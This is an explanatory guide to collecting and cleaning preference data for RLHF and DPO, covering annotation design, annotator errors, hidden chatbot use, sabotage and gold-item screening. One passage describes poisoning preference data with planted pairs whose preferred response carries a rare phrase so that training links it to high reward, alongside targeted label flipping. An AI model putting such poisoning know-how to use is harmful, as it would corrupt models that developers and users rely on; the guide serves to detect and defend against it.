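# Building and cleaning preference datasets for language models: missing, careless and malicious annotations

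## What preference data is and how it goes wrong

Preference data consists of judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it to train language models in qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact, clarity or the pace of a story. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

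Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response someone preferred. The people who supply the labels, called annotators, may be crowd workers, hired experts or ordinary users. Their errors affect the reward model and, through it, the behaviour of the finished system.

### One pair, from prompt to trained model

HelpSteer3-Preference is a public dataset of 40,476 such comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its documentation, *HelpSteer 3*, includes one record in full. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that "encrypts" a line of text by reversing the order of the words, then reversing the letters within each word, then inserting the first letter of each word between each pair of letters. The user adds that the input will have at most 20 words.

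For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) created records like this by taking coding prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, and generating two responses to each prompt with two different models from a pool of 17. In the encryption example, both programs reverse the words and the letters, but only Response 1 then inserts the extra letters. Given the single word "cat", Response 1 prints "ttatc" and Response 2 prints "tac". Even "ttatc" is open to dispute, because the program inserts the first letter of the reversed word. A reader who takes "first letter" to mean the original *c* would expect "tcacc".

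Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently. Those judging code needed work experience in software engineering. Each annotator either chose a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of explanation. Annotators could search the web but could not use AI tools. In the encryption record, the three annotators gave scores of −1, −3 and −2, so they all preferred Response 1 but disagreed about how much better it was.

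Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data by dropping every sample that any annotator had marked "neither valid". For each remaining sample, they kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than 2 points. The encryption scores differ by exactly 2 points, so they kept the pair, with an average score of −2.

The published record holds the prompt, both responses, the average, and the three scores with their reasons. It has no field for who the annotators were, when they worked or which response they saw first. Training strips away more. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), which loads the dataset for training, a negative average makes Response 1 "chosen" and a positive one makes Response 2 "chosen"; the strength of the preference and the reasons disappear. An average of 0, which arises when opposing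 votes cancel out, puts Response 1 in both columns. Such a pair compares a text with itself, and a model can learn nothing from it. (Wang and colleagues left these ties out when they trained their own reward models.)

As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the other response in the pair, and both may be wrong. Response 1, for example, won its comparison even though its output is wrong on one reading of the prompt.

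### The Bradley–Terry model, reward models and DPO

A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. To learn those numbers from choices, it needs a rule that connects the two, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

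Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

The difference between the score of the preferred response and the score of the other is the reward margin, m. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

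loss = −log P(preferred response wins) = log(1 + e^(−m))

A pair with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31. Reversing its label changes the margin to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31. Wrong labels have the largest effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1 / (1 + e^m). For example, if the model correctly separates two responses by 4 points, the magnitude is 0.018 for a correct label and 0.982 for a reversed one, about 55 times as large.

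Wang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, because models trained with this type of loss are known to overfit after that. Their best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model picks the better response. In the last stage, they had a language model write four responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. No annotator looks at those responses, so a systematic error in the reward model can recur across all of them.

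Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measuring both probabilities against a reference copy of the model. Lambert derives the DPO loss from the same Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the reward model's score with the change in log-probability times a constant, so a wrong label enters the DPO loss in the same way as it enters a reward model's loss.

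### Seven faults and the traces they leave

NVIDIA also published written comments on the two encryption programs. One annotator complained that Response 1 neither reverses the words nor enforces the 20-word limit, though its code does both. Another said Response 1 inserts the wrong letter, and a third said the prompt is ambiguous about which letter to insert. The last two disagree in good faith about what the user wanted. The first comment is false, but we can't tell from it whether the annotator misread the code, skimmed it or pasted in a chatbot's opinion. Very different faults can look alike in a single record, and telling them apart usually requires a pattern across many records or facts about how a label was produced.

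If nobody judges a pair, the finished dataset doesn't show that a judgment is missing. The gap is visible only in a log of which pairs were sent to annotators and which came back. How much harm it does depends on why the judgment is missing. For example, the HelpSteer3 guidelines told annotators to skip prompts for medical, legal or financial advice, prompts that need knowledge from after July 2024, and prompts for unsafe content. A reward model trained on the resulting data has no direct evidence on those subjects, even though users will raise them.

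Honest mistakes show up as conflicts with a program's actual output, with a gold item (a pair whose right answer is already known), with other annotators, or with the same person's earlier answers. Such conflicts are common. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the median annotator gave conflicting scores, 15 or more points apart, on over half of the similar prompts they rated, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure was about a third. Some of those conflicts may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, but the numbers are too high to blame on a few bad workers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that labels shift systematically as the annotator's state changes during the work. Averaging would not remove such a shift if it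 affected everyone alike, and looking for it would require a timestamp on each label.

Honest differences in values remain no matter how many people judge a pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets by the cause of the dispute. People disagreed about how long a response should be, how to format it, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. These differences appear in the data as a stable split that follows some feature of the responses or some group of annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise treats systematic variation, unlike random variation, as structure that a model can learn.

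The usual cleaning rules do not distinguish honest disagreement from error. HelpSteer3 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Wang and colleagues credit this partly to removing outlying scores and disputed samples. That filtering discarded honest disagreement along with the errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a finer approach, filtering out logically inconsistent labels and modeling the remaining disagreement, for instance when one annotator rates two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". This would preserve the spread between −1 and −3 in the encryption pair, but it helps less when two people prefer opposite responses, each for a sound reason.

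Someone who clicks at random matches the gold items about half the time and tends to finish too soon. For comparisons of long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) sets an expected time of 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and flags and resamples anything under 3 minutes. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response pulls the average score to one side; in HelpSteer3 the average is −0.003, close to perfect balance. Truly random clicks do mild damage. If they make up a fifth of the labels, a response that should win 73% of the time wins 68%, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but the responses stay in the same order.

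When an annotator secretly uses a chatbot to do the work, the signs of carelessness disappear, because the reasons are fluent, the answers are consistent, and annotators who use the same chatbot agree with one another. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Their majority is then right about 90% of the time. If all three copy one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though agreement is higher. The errors are also biased. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Some datasets openly use an LLM judge (a language model prompted to pick the better response), which lets users allow for the bias, but they can't do so when the use is hidden.

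A deliberately flipped label can be identical in the dataset to an honest mistake, with an ordinary prompt, two ordinary responses, and the wrong one marked as preferred. A saboteur who reverses every answer can be detected because they match the gold items far less than half the time, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A more careful saboteur, perhaps a paid annotator, answers honestly except on one subject and leaves only a small cluster of odd labels there.

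The problem with a planted pair is in the text of the responses, which the attacker writes. The label may be one that any honest annotator would confirm. For example, the preferred response might be the better one but also contain a rare phrase, so that training links the phrase to a high score. When the label is correct, looking for annotator disagreement or wrong labels won't reveal the attack. The remaining signs are a suspicious correlation between some feature of the text and being preferred, and perhaps a common source for the records that share that feature.

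Because of these differences, a remedy for one problem can worsen or miss another. Assigning more annotators to each pair reduces the effect of mistakes and random clicks, but it also outvotes honest minorities and does little when annotators use the same chatbot. Relabelling corrects flipped labels but makes planted pairs look sound. No treatment of the existing labels can reveal what the missing ones would have been.

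### Random, targeted and arbitrary corruption

The corruption rate, the share of labels in a dataset that are wrong or manipulated, is by itself a poor guide to the damage they do. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 100 of them about doses of medicine, and a corruption rate of 1%. If the 100 bad labels fall at random, about one of them will be on a pair about doses. If an attacker chooses where they go, all 100 can be, and the reward model learns to prefer wrong answers about doses to right ones. Collecting more data helps against random errors, which tend to average out, but not against an attacker who adds bad labels in proportion to the size of the dataset.

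Research on robust methods does not always distinguish careless from malicious annotations. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) considers datasets in which some comparisons are missing and others are malicious. To show how badly an ordinary ranking method can fail, it constructs an adversary who intentionally flips true results, but its simulations corrupt entries at random. With 15 responses to a prompt for a travel post about Hawaii, deleting 10% of the comparisons and corrupting 10% badly distorted the ranking. The paper's method recovered the correct order, which is good evidence that it can handle random corruption but weaker evidence that it can handle an adversary who chooses which comparisons to corrupt.

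A more cautious approach, called Huber contamination after the statistician Peter Huber, assumes nothing about the bad records except a limit on their number. In its classical form, each record comes from the true source with probability 1 − ε and from some arbitrary source with probability ε. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger version for preference data, in which an attacker inspects all N records, then changes up to εN of them in any way, including the label, the responses or both. This definition covers mistakes, random clicks, flips and planted pairs, but not missing judgments.

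Such a broad assumption has drawbacks. The method of Mandal and colleagues needs the corruption rate, ε, as an input, and few projects know theirs. It fits the reward model to the share 1 − ε of the records that agree with it best and ignores the rest. This removes flipped labels that contradict most of the data, but it can also remove the labels of an honest minority, and it may keep a planted pair whose label is plausible. The guarantee also depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible situations. With even coverage, the worst-case loss in the trained system's performance grows almost in proportion to ε. Under one of the weaker conditions, it grows with the fourth root of ε, which for a corruption rate of 1% is 0.32 rather than 0.01, before any constants.

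Since no method handles every fault, the work is spread over the whole pipeline:

| Step | Faults it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the collection | Subjects without judgments, ambiguous prompts | Anything annotators do later |
| Screening annotators | Random clicks, hidden AI use, crude label flips | Selective flips by someone who passes the checks |
| Combining judgments | Honest mistakes, random clicks, differences of values | Errors that several annotators share |
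| Handling gaps | Missing judgments | Wrong judgments |
| Cleaning pairs | Mistakes and flips that contradict similar pairs | Planted pairs with plausible labels |
| Defending against planted data | Planted pairs, clusters of flips from one source | Attacks that resemble ordinary data |
| Training | Scattered errors left over from earlier steps | Errors concentrated on one subject |
| Testing the result | Damage from any fault, on the subjects tested | Damage on subjects without a test |

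## Planning the collection: pairs, answer options and assignment of annotators

Before annotators judge any pairs, a team must choose the prompts and responses, write guidelines, design the page where annotators answer, and decide who judges what. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists these decisions and notes that technical reports often give partial reasons for them or none. The reasons matter because cleaning the data later cannot undo most of these choices.

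### Choosing prompts and responses

Annotators can only choose among the responses they see. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort that draws on their faith, but if every candidate response is secular, no label can record that preference. To find out how common this problem is, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the models' English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

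Most projects generate candidates by sampling several responses independently from a model. When Zhang and colleagues did this, on average only 15% of their sets of four included a response with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they instead asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in one go. Models fine-tuned on these varied sets learned whichever values were preferred in the labels, winning about 70–90% of comparisons with the original model, while models fine-tuned on the independently sampled sets stayed near 50%. An LLM judge both labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data but doesn't measure how satisfied real users would be.

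Another way to choose pairs is to take responses that the current model scores similarly. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses to each prompt and sent the two with the smallest reward margin for labelling. This worked better than choosing pairs at random, and choosing the two with the largest margin worked worse than random. However, the labels came from a reward model rather than people, who find close pairs hard to judge. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models, and fewer ties between other models. A team that selects close pairs for people to label should therefore expect noisier labels than the reward model gave.

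Prompts can also be chosen for the failures they expose. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had seven experts in Islamic ethics and related fields compare three models' responses side by side, after finding that more than three long responses overloaded them. The experts kept a prompt only if at least one response was unacceptable. This focuses scarce expert time on prompts that a model handles badly, but the resulting dataset can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter such failures. In a blind test, experts preferred the model trained with the added preference pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the old one in 20.9%, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

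### Guidelines, scales, ties and display order

Guidelines set out which qualities annotators should consider and which matter most. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalise responses in the wrong language and, for code, to check whether the program had enough comments. Asking about separate qualities first can make overall judgments more consistent. *DMoERM* (2024) split 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. Annotators who scored five aspects, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference agreed with one another more often than annotators who gave the preference directly. Higher agreement may mean only that everyone is applying the same checklist, so the choice of qualities on it needs a justification.

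Different groups of annotators can use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, one company supplied the annotators for general, science and code prompts, and their scores cluster around −2 and 2. Scores from the multilingual annotators, supplied by another company, cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Sending the same few hundred pairs to both companies would have distinguished between these explanations.

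Neither HelpSteer3 nor its predecessor lets annotators choose a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead dropped pairs whose average vote was near zero, such as one with votes of −1, −1 and 1. This works only with several votes per pair. If a pair has a single annotator who sees no difference, the forced choice is effectively random, and nothing in the dataset shows this. Ties are common when annotators can choose them. In MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, they make up 26% of the annotations that *ResponseRank* (2025) analysed.

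The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so many projects discard them, which exaggerates how clear the preferences are. Suppose 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. Without the ties, A gets 75% of the votes. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A gets 60%. It is better to store the ties and decide later how to count them.

Annotators need an "Unsure" option separate from the one for equal responses, because being unable to judge a pair is different from finding the responses equal. The option also needs a rule for when to use it, or annotators can use it to finish quickly. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, crowd workers could choose "Unsure" only if they still couldn't decide after rereading the definition and examples. Each "Unsure" answer is a missing judgment, and a later section covers how to correct for those.

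The software should randomise which response appears first, separately for each annotator, and save the order. Position bias is severe in LLM judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four LLM judges, asked to pick the better of two summaries, chose the same position before and after a swap on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Human position bias in HelpSteer3 looks much smaller, but the average could also be near zero because some annotators favour the left response and others the right. Ruling that out requires both the saved order and an annotator identifier.

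### The PrivacyAlign annotation page

For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgments on 1,350 pairs to teach AI assistants what to keep private. In one scenario, a healthcare administrator asks an assistant to email a school about a boy's vision test and include the doctor's note. The annotation page shows the instruction, some background, and the two candidate emails side by side.

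The annotator first ticks whether each email leaks sensitive information or misses relevant information, and describes each fault in at least six words. For the vision test, one annotator ticked "leaks" for both emails because Assistant A had mentioned the mother's job loss and Assistant B had copied in the school nurse without being asked. The annotator then picks one of five answers, from "Assistant A is better" through "Tie" to "Assistant B is better", or "Unsure / Flag for Review", and must write an explanation of at least 12 words.

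Annotators see a warning, which they can dismiss, if they prefer the only email they marked as leaking, call a tie between emails with different faults, or try to save in under 90 seconds. After submitting an answer, they see an AI-written list of the information in each email and can revise their answer. This order lets them correct oversights without the list influencing their first judgment. A team that copies the design should save both the first and the final answer, since the difference between them measures the AI's influence.

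Explanations make some mistakes easy to find, because a reader can compare the stated reason with the response. They are weaker evidence that the annotator holds the preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not notice that researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

Annotators saw the two emails but not the long record of files and messages behind them, so they judged omissions largely by comparing one email with the other. If both left out the same important fact, annotators could not tell. A pair was included only if three language models all agreed that both emails were sensible and that at least one leaked information, and most of the models agreed on which email was better. A pair could therefore be excluded because a model missed a leak. These criteria also left few close calls, which probably helped annotators agree on 78.1% of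 preferences.

Each person could judge only six pairs, which limits the damage any one annotator can do but provides too few answers to estimate someone's reliability. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, which makes individual patterns much easier to see.

### Spending 9,000 judgments

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 9,000 judgments would take three to four and a half weeks and cost $900 to $6,300. A team with that budget could have 9,000 pairs judged once each, or 3,000 pairs judged by three annotators each.

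If every annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

| | 9,000 pairs, one judgment each | 3,000 pairs, three judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 6,300 | 2,352 |
| Wrong labels | 2,700 (30%) | 648 (21.6%) |
| Pairs with visible disagreement | 0 | 1,890 |
| Wrong labels with no disagreement to reveal them | 2,700 | 81 |

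With single judgments, the team gets 2.7 times as many correct labels but has no way to tell a hard pair from a careless answer. If an annotator lies about one subject, there are also no other judgments of those pairs to compare with the false ones. Gold items, which the section on screening covers, give some protection, but only for the subjects they include.

With an overlap of three, 567 of the 648 wrong majorities fall among the 1,890 disputed pairs, where a reviewer can look for them. The other 81 are unanimous, so they look like the safest labels in the dataset. The team also learns nothing about the 6,000 pairs it didn't collect. If 1% of the original 9,000 concerned doses of medicine, a random third would include about 30 of those pairs instead of 90.

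Overlap can also depend on whether the first annotators agree. Tamber and colleagues collected two judgments for each training pair and asked for more when there was no clear majority, for an average of 2.47. If annotators are right 70% of the time, two agree on 58% of pairs, and the rest need a third vote. The final accuracy is 78.4%, the same as with three votes on every pair, but each pair needs an average of only 2.42 judgments, so 9,000 judgments cover about 3,700 pairs. However, agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, since about 16% of the labels on which two people agree are wrong, compared with 7% when three agree.

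Research on related problems supports labelling more items, rather than collecting more labels per item, when the goal is to find out which of two systems is better. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers, it is better to spend a budget on one label for each of many examples than on majority votes for fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human evaluations ranked systems more stably with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicted how panels of annotators would label items, found that spreading the labels across items did better at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14.

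Each item needs more annotators when the aim is also to measure the spread of opinion. Three people from an evenly divided population will be unanimous a quarter of the time. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest budget that allows reliable evaluation while taking disagreement into account, and found that it almost always involved more than ten people per item. For DICES, a dataset of safety judgments on chatbot conversations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis followed each person across items.

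These studies concern evaluation and prediction, so they offer only indirect evidence about training a reward model. More pairs do not always help with that training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small curated set barely improved its reward model. For most projects a mixed plan seems sensible, such as 7,500 pairs judged once and a random 150 judged by ten people each. The 150 show how much people disagree and whether particular annotators' answers differ noticeably from the others', and the rest provide coverage.

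### Who judges what

The calculations above treat annotators as interchangeable. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies what happens when annotators differ and the person assigning the work knows how they differ. Suppose Alice tends to call health responses unsafe and Bob tends to do the same for political responses. Both responses will probably be labelled unsafe if Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, and safe if they swap. Both annotators answer honestly and do the same amount of work in either case.

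To test this on real judgments, Liu and colleagues used datasets in which people had already judged many items. They predicted each person's answers on new items from that person's past answers, then chose the assignment with the highest total predicted score. Every person kept the same workload and every item the same number of judges. For DICES, the demographic mix of each item's judges also stayed the same. They then trained a model on the chosen people's real answers. This kind of steering depends on people being harsh about some subjects and lenient about others, because someone who is harsh about everything contributes the same number of harsh answers under any assignment.

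The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the trained model flagged new DICES conversations as unsafe, compared with the average for six assignments made without looking at judgments. Every item had three judges. S1 and S2 are two ways of dividing the same 350 conversations into past, training and test items.

| Design | People | Training items | Items per person | Change in unsafe flags | 95% interval |
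|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, S1 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.13 | 48.48 to 76.65 |
| 350 conversations, S2 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.02 | 0.05 to 12.70 |
| 990 conversations, smaller | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.88 | 5.02 to 13.05 |
| 990 conversations, larger | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.11 | −2.58 to 14.06 |

The 63-point shift is large, but it occurred in only one split. A different language model also shifted far more on S1 (37 points) than on S2 (2.4 points). In the larger design, the interval includes zero, and an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments gave −5.54. Models trained on different neutral assignments in the larger design disagreed on 13% of decisions, so even a neutral choice of who judges what can affect a model's decisions when each item has three judges.

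The second dataset, in which 48 people rated how hazardous road videos look, gives steadier results. The training set had 288 videos, each rated by three people, and each person rated 18 of them. Steering upward raised the model's scores by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale and its rate of high-hazard flags by 12.47 percentage points. Steering downward lowered the scores by 3.46 points and the flag rate by 9.47 percentage points. Upward steering increased the model's mean squared error from 0.0419 to 0.0485, but downward steering increased it only to 0.0424, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss downward steering.

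Liu and colleagues then assigned half of the items by a public rule that ignored past judgments and let the collector choose the rest. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.04 points to 2.76, and with a second type of image model from 9.00 to 3.47. The number of judgments stayed the same, but nearly 40% of the gap remained, and the result comes only from the road videos. Another rule, which fixed how many items of each kind a person judged, narrowed the gap on the videos by roughly 2 points compared with arbitrary groupings. On DICES it showed no clear benefit, and in S2 it widened the gap in unsafe flags by 24 percentage points.

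Both datasets contain ratings of single items, but Liu and colleagues also prove a result about preference pairs. In the smallest case, 27 people each rank three responses, and the full group splits 15 to 12 on every pair. If each person judges one pair and each pair gets nine judges, someone who knows the rankings can assign the judges so that the majority on any pair goes either way, 7 to 2 or 3 to 6. The example depends on narrow majorities. If 23 of the 27 agreed on a pair, no choice of nine judges could reverse the result.

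Gold items and searches for wrong labels won't detect this kind of steering, because every label is honest. The simplest defence is to assign pairs at random among the people qualified to judge them. Where availability or expertise makes that impractical, the team can make as many assignments as possible by a public rule and hide annotators' past answers from whoever makes the rest.

### The provenance record

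An audit of assignments needs a log of them, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that detailed task-routing logs are often missing from preference datasets, although timestamps are often available. The log has to start before the first answer arrives, so that it includes offers nobody took up. At a minimum, a team should save the following:

| Field | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
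| Prompt, both responses, and where each came from | Planted text, subjects with few pairs |
| Annotator's pseudonym and supplier | Careless or dishonest individuals, differences between companies |
| Every offer of a pair, including those skipped or abandoned | Missing judgments and who left them |
| Assignment rule, random seed, and what the assigner could see | Steering through the choice of judges |
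| Display order | Habitual left or right choices |
| Times when the annotator opened the pair and submitted the answer | Rushed work, shifts during a session |
| Version of the guidelines and page | Changes in labels caused by changes in the rules |
| Each original answer and explanation, including ties, "unsure" and revisions | Honest splits that an average hides, influence of AI assistance |

The team must store individual answers separately from any combined label so that it can later recount the votes or weight them by reliability. Corrections should be new entries with a name, time and reason, and the old answer should remain in place. To detect secret changes, the team can compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log and give it to someone who has no access to the data. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the log, so a later mismatch shows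 that someone edited it. It doesn't show whether an annotator's original answer was honest.

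## Screening annotators for carelessness, AI use and sabotage

Teams can't tell from a log of submitted labels whether annotators read the responses, so they use other checks. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) lists training and qualification tests as typical controls before a task, gold items and attention checks during it, and filtering out bad contributions afterwards.

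### Identity checks and qualification tests

Identity checks should prevent annotators whom a company has removed from returning under another name, and ensure that three judgments of a pair come from three different people. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce AI training data, uses several. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer who answered an AI interviewer's questions about her CV, then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

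Scale AI, another large supplier, seems to have checked much less when it provided experts to train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc., which was based on internal documents. It reported that between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees the work required. Some people who had been removed got back in by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Former contractors said there was too much spam to catch it all, so it is disputed how much reached Google.

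Even a thorough check at sign-up shows only who opened the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Pay depends on the country, so a worker in Kenya earns more through a Spanish or Canadian account and splits the money with its owner. Workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through a household connection and so evade VPN checks.

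AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested the market under false names. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an account with a reporter's Spanish details, and the reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. They also paid $100 for an existing account and never received it, so some of the offers are scams. But when they advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, they heard from experienced workers in Kenya. One showed images of his work on an Italian account, and another said a Canadian owner gave him 50%. Outlier did not answer the reporters' questions directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. One account manager complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests the monitoring has some effect.

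Someone using a borrowed account may label carefully, but the record of where the labels came from is still wrong, which matters if the project wants the preferences of people in Spain. A team that controls several accounts could also supply all three judgments of the same pair. Repeating the identity check at random moments during the work would make it harder to borrow an account or to control several.

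Qualification tests check ability. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises that they cover the different questions in the task, since someone who can judge essays may be unable to judge code. Qualifying can also be a burden on workers. According to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), it takes almost 200 hours to earn the common qualification of 5,000 approved tasks, and people who fail a screening test go unpaid for that work. A fairer method is to pay a broad group for a trial task and keep those who do well. Passing a test is weak evidence of how hard someone will work later, so teams also test annotators without warning during the job.

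### Gold items and their error rates

The team hides gold items among ordinary pairs and counts how many each annotator gets right. Suppose there are 20, and 11 or fewer correct answers means failure. If an annotator matches each gold answer with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(fail) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 0 to 11

About 1% of annotators who are 80% accurate fail the check against gold answers, and about 25% of annotators who click at random pass. If an annotator who could be 80% accurate always picks the response they think is worse, they match 20% of the gold answers and pass about once in 10,000 tries.

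The table shows how results change with the number of items when the pass mark is set so that about 1% of good annotators fail. The "half attentive" annotator reads half of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest, so they are right 65% of the time.

| Gold items | Correct answers needed | 80% accurate annotators who fail | Half attentive annotators who pass | Random clickers who pass | Annotators reversing every answer who pass |
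|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.6% | 91% | 62% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.0% | 76% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 26 | 0.8% | 57% | 4.0% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 71 | 1.1% | 12% | 0.002% | under 0.001% |

Forty gold items are enough to catch most random clickers, but it takes about 100 to catch most people who do half the job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By that rule, a worker who provides 400 labels gets 20 gold items, and a worker would have to provide 10,000 labels to get 100 gold items.

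Even if only 1% of good annotators fail the 20-item test, they can be a substantial share of those who fail. If 50 of 1,000 annotators click at random and the other 950 are 80% accurate, about 37 clickers and 9 good annotators will fail. About a fifth of those who fail will have done nothing wrong. If the team repeats the test with new items every week, about 41% of good annotators will fail at least once in a year. Adding up results over several weeks is safer than acting on each one separately.

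All these figures apply only to gold items with clear answers. If 70% of people prefer one of the two responses, two attentive people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a random clicker agrees with an attentive person 50% of the time. Telling an attentive person from a clicker, with a 5% risk of error each way, then takes over 400 such response pairs. If 95% of people prefer the same response, two attentive people agree 90.5% of the time, and 13 pairs are enough.

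In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how divided people are on the pairs in four real datasets. For three of the datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 ordinary pairs per annotator to distinguish someone paying full attention from someone paying somewhat less. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to recheck a few hundred of them, and the company could just as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

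In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for clear pairs cheaply by selecting those on which an existing reward model was most certain. In most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label over 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. Experts can then discard doubtful pairs.

The same researchers had 90 people on the crowd-work site Prolific judge nine pairs each, two of them gold items. Half saw two clear pairs that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response, a common kind of attention check. Among people who saw the ordinary-looking gold items, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Among people who saw the instructions,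 the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking items seem to separate careful from careless people slightly better, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference could be due to chance.

### What gold items miss

Gold items work well against crude sabotage, which does occur. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A contractor who did each half the time would match about 35% of gold answers and have about a 2% chance of passing the 20-item test. This is one anonymous person's account, so it doesn't show how common such sabotage is.

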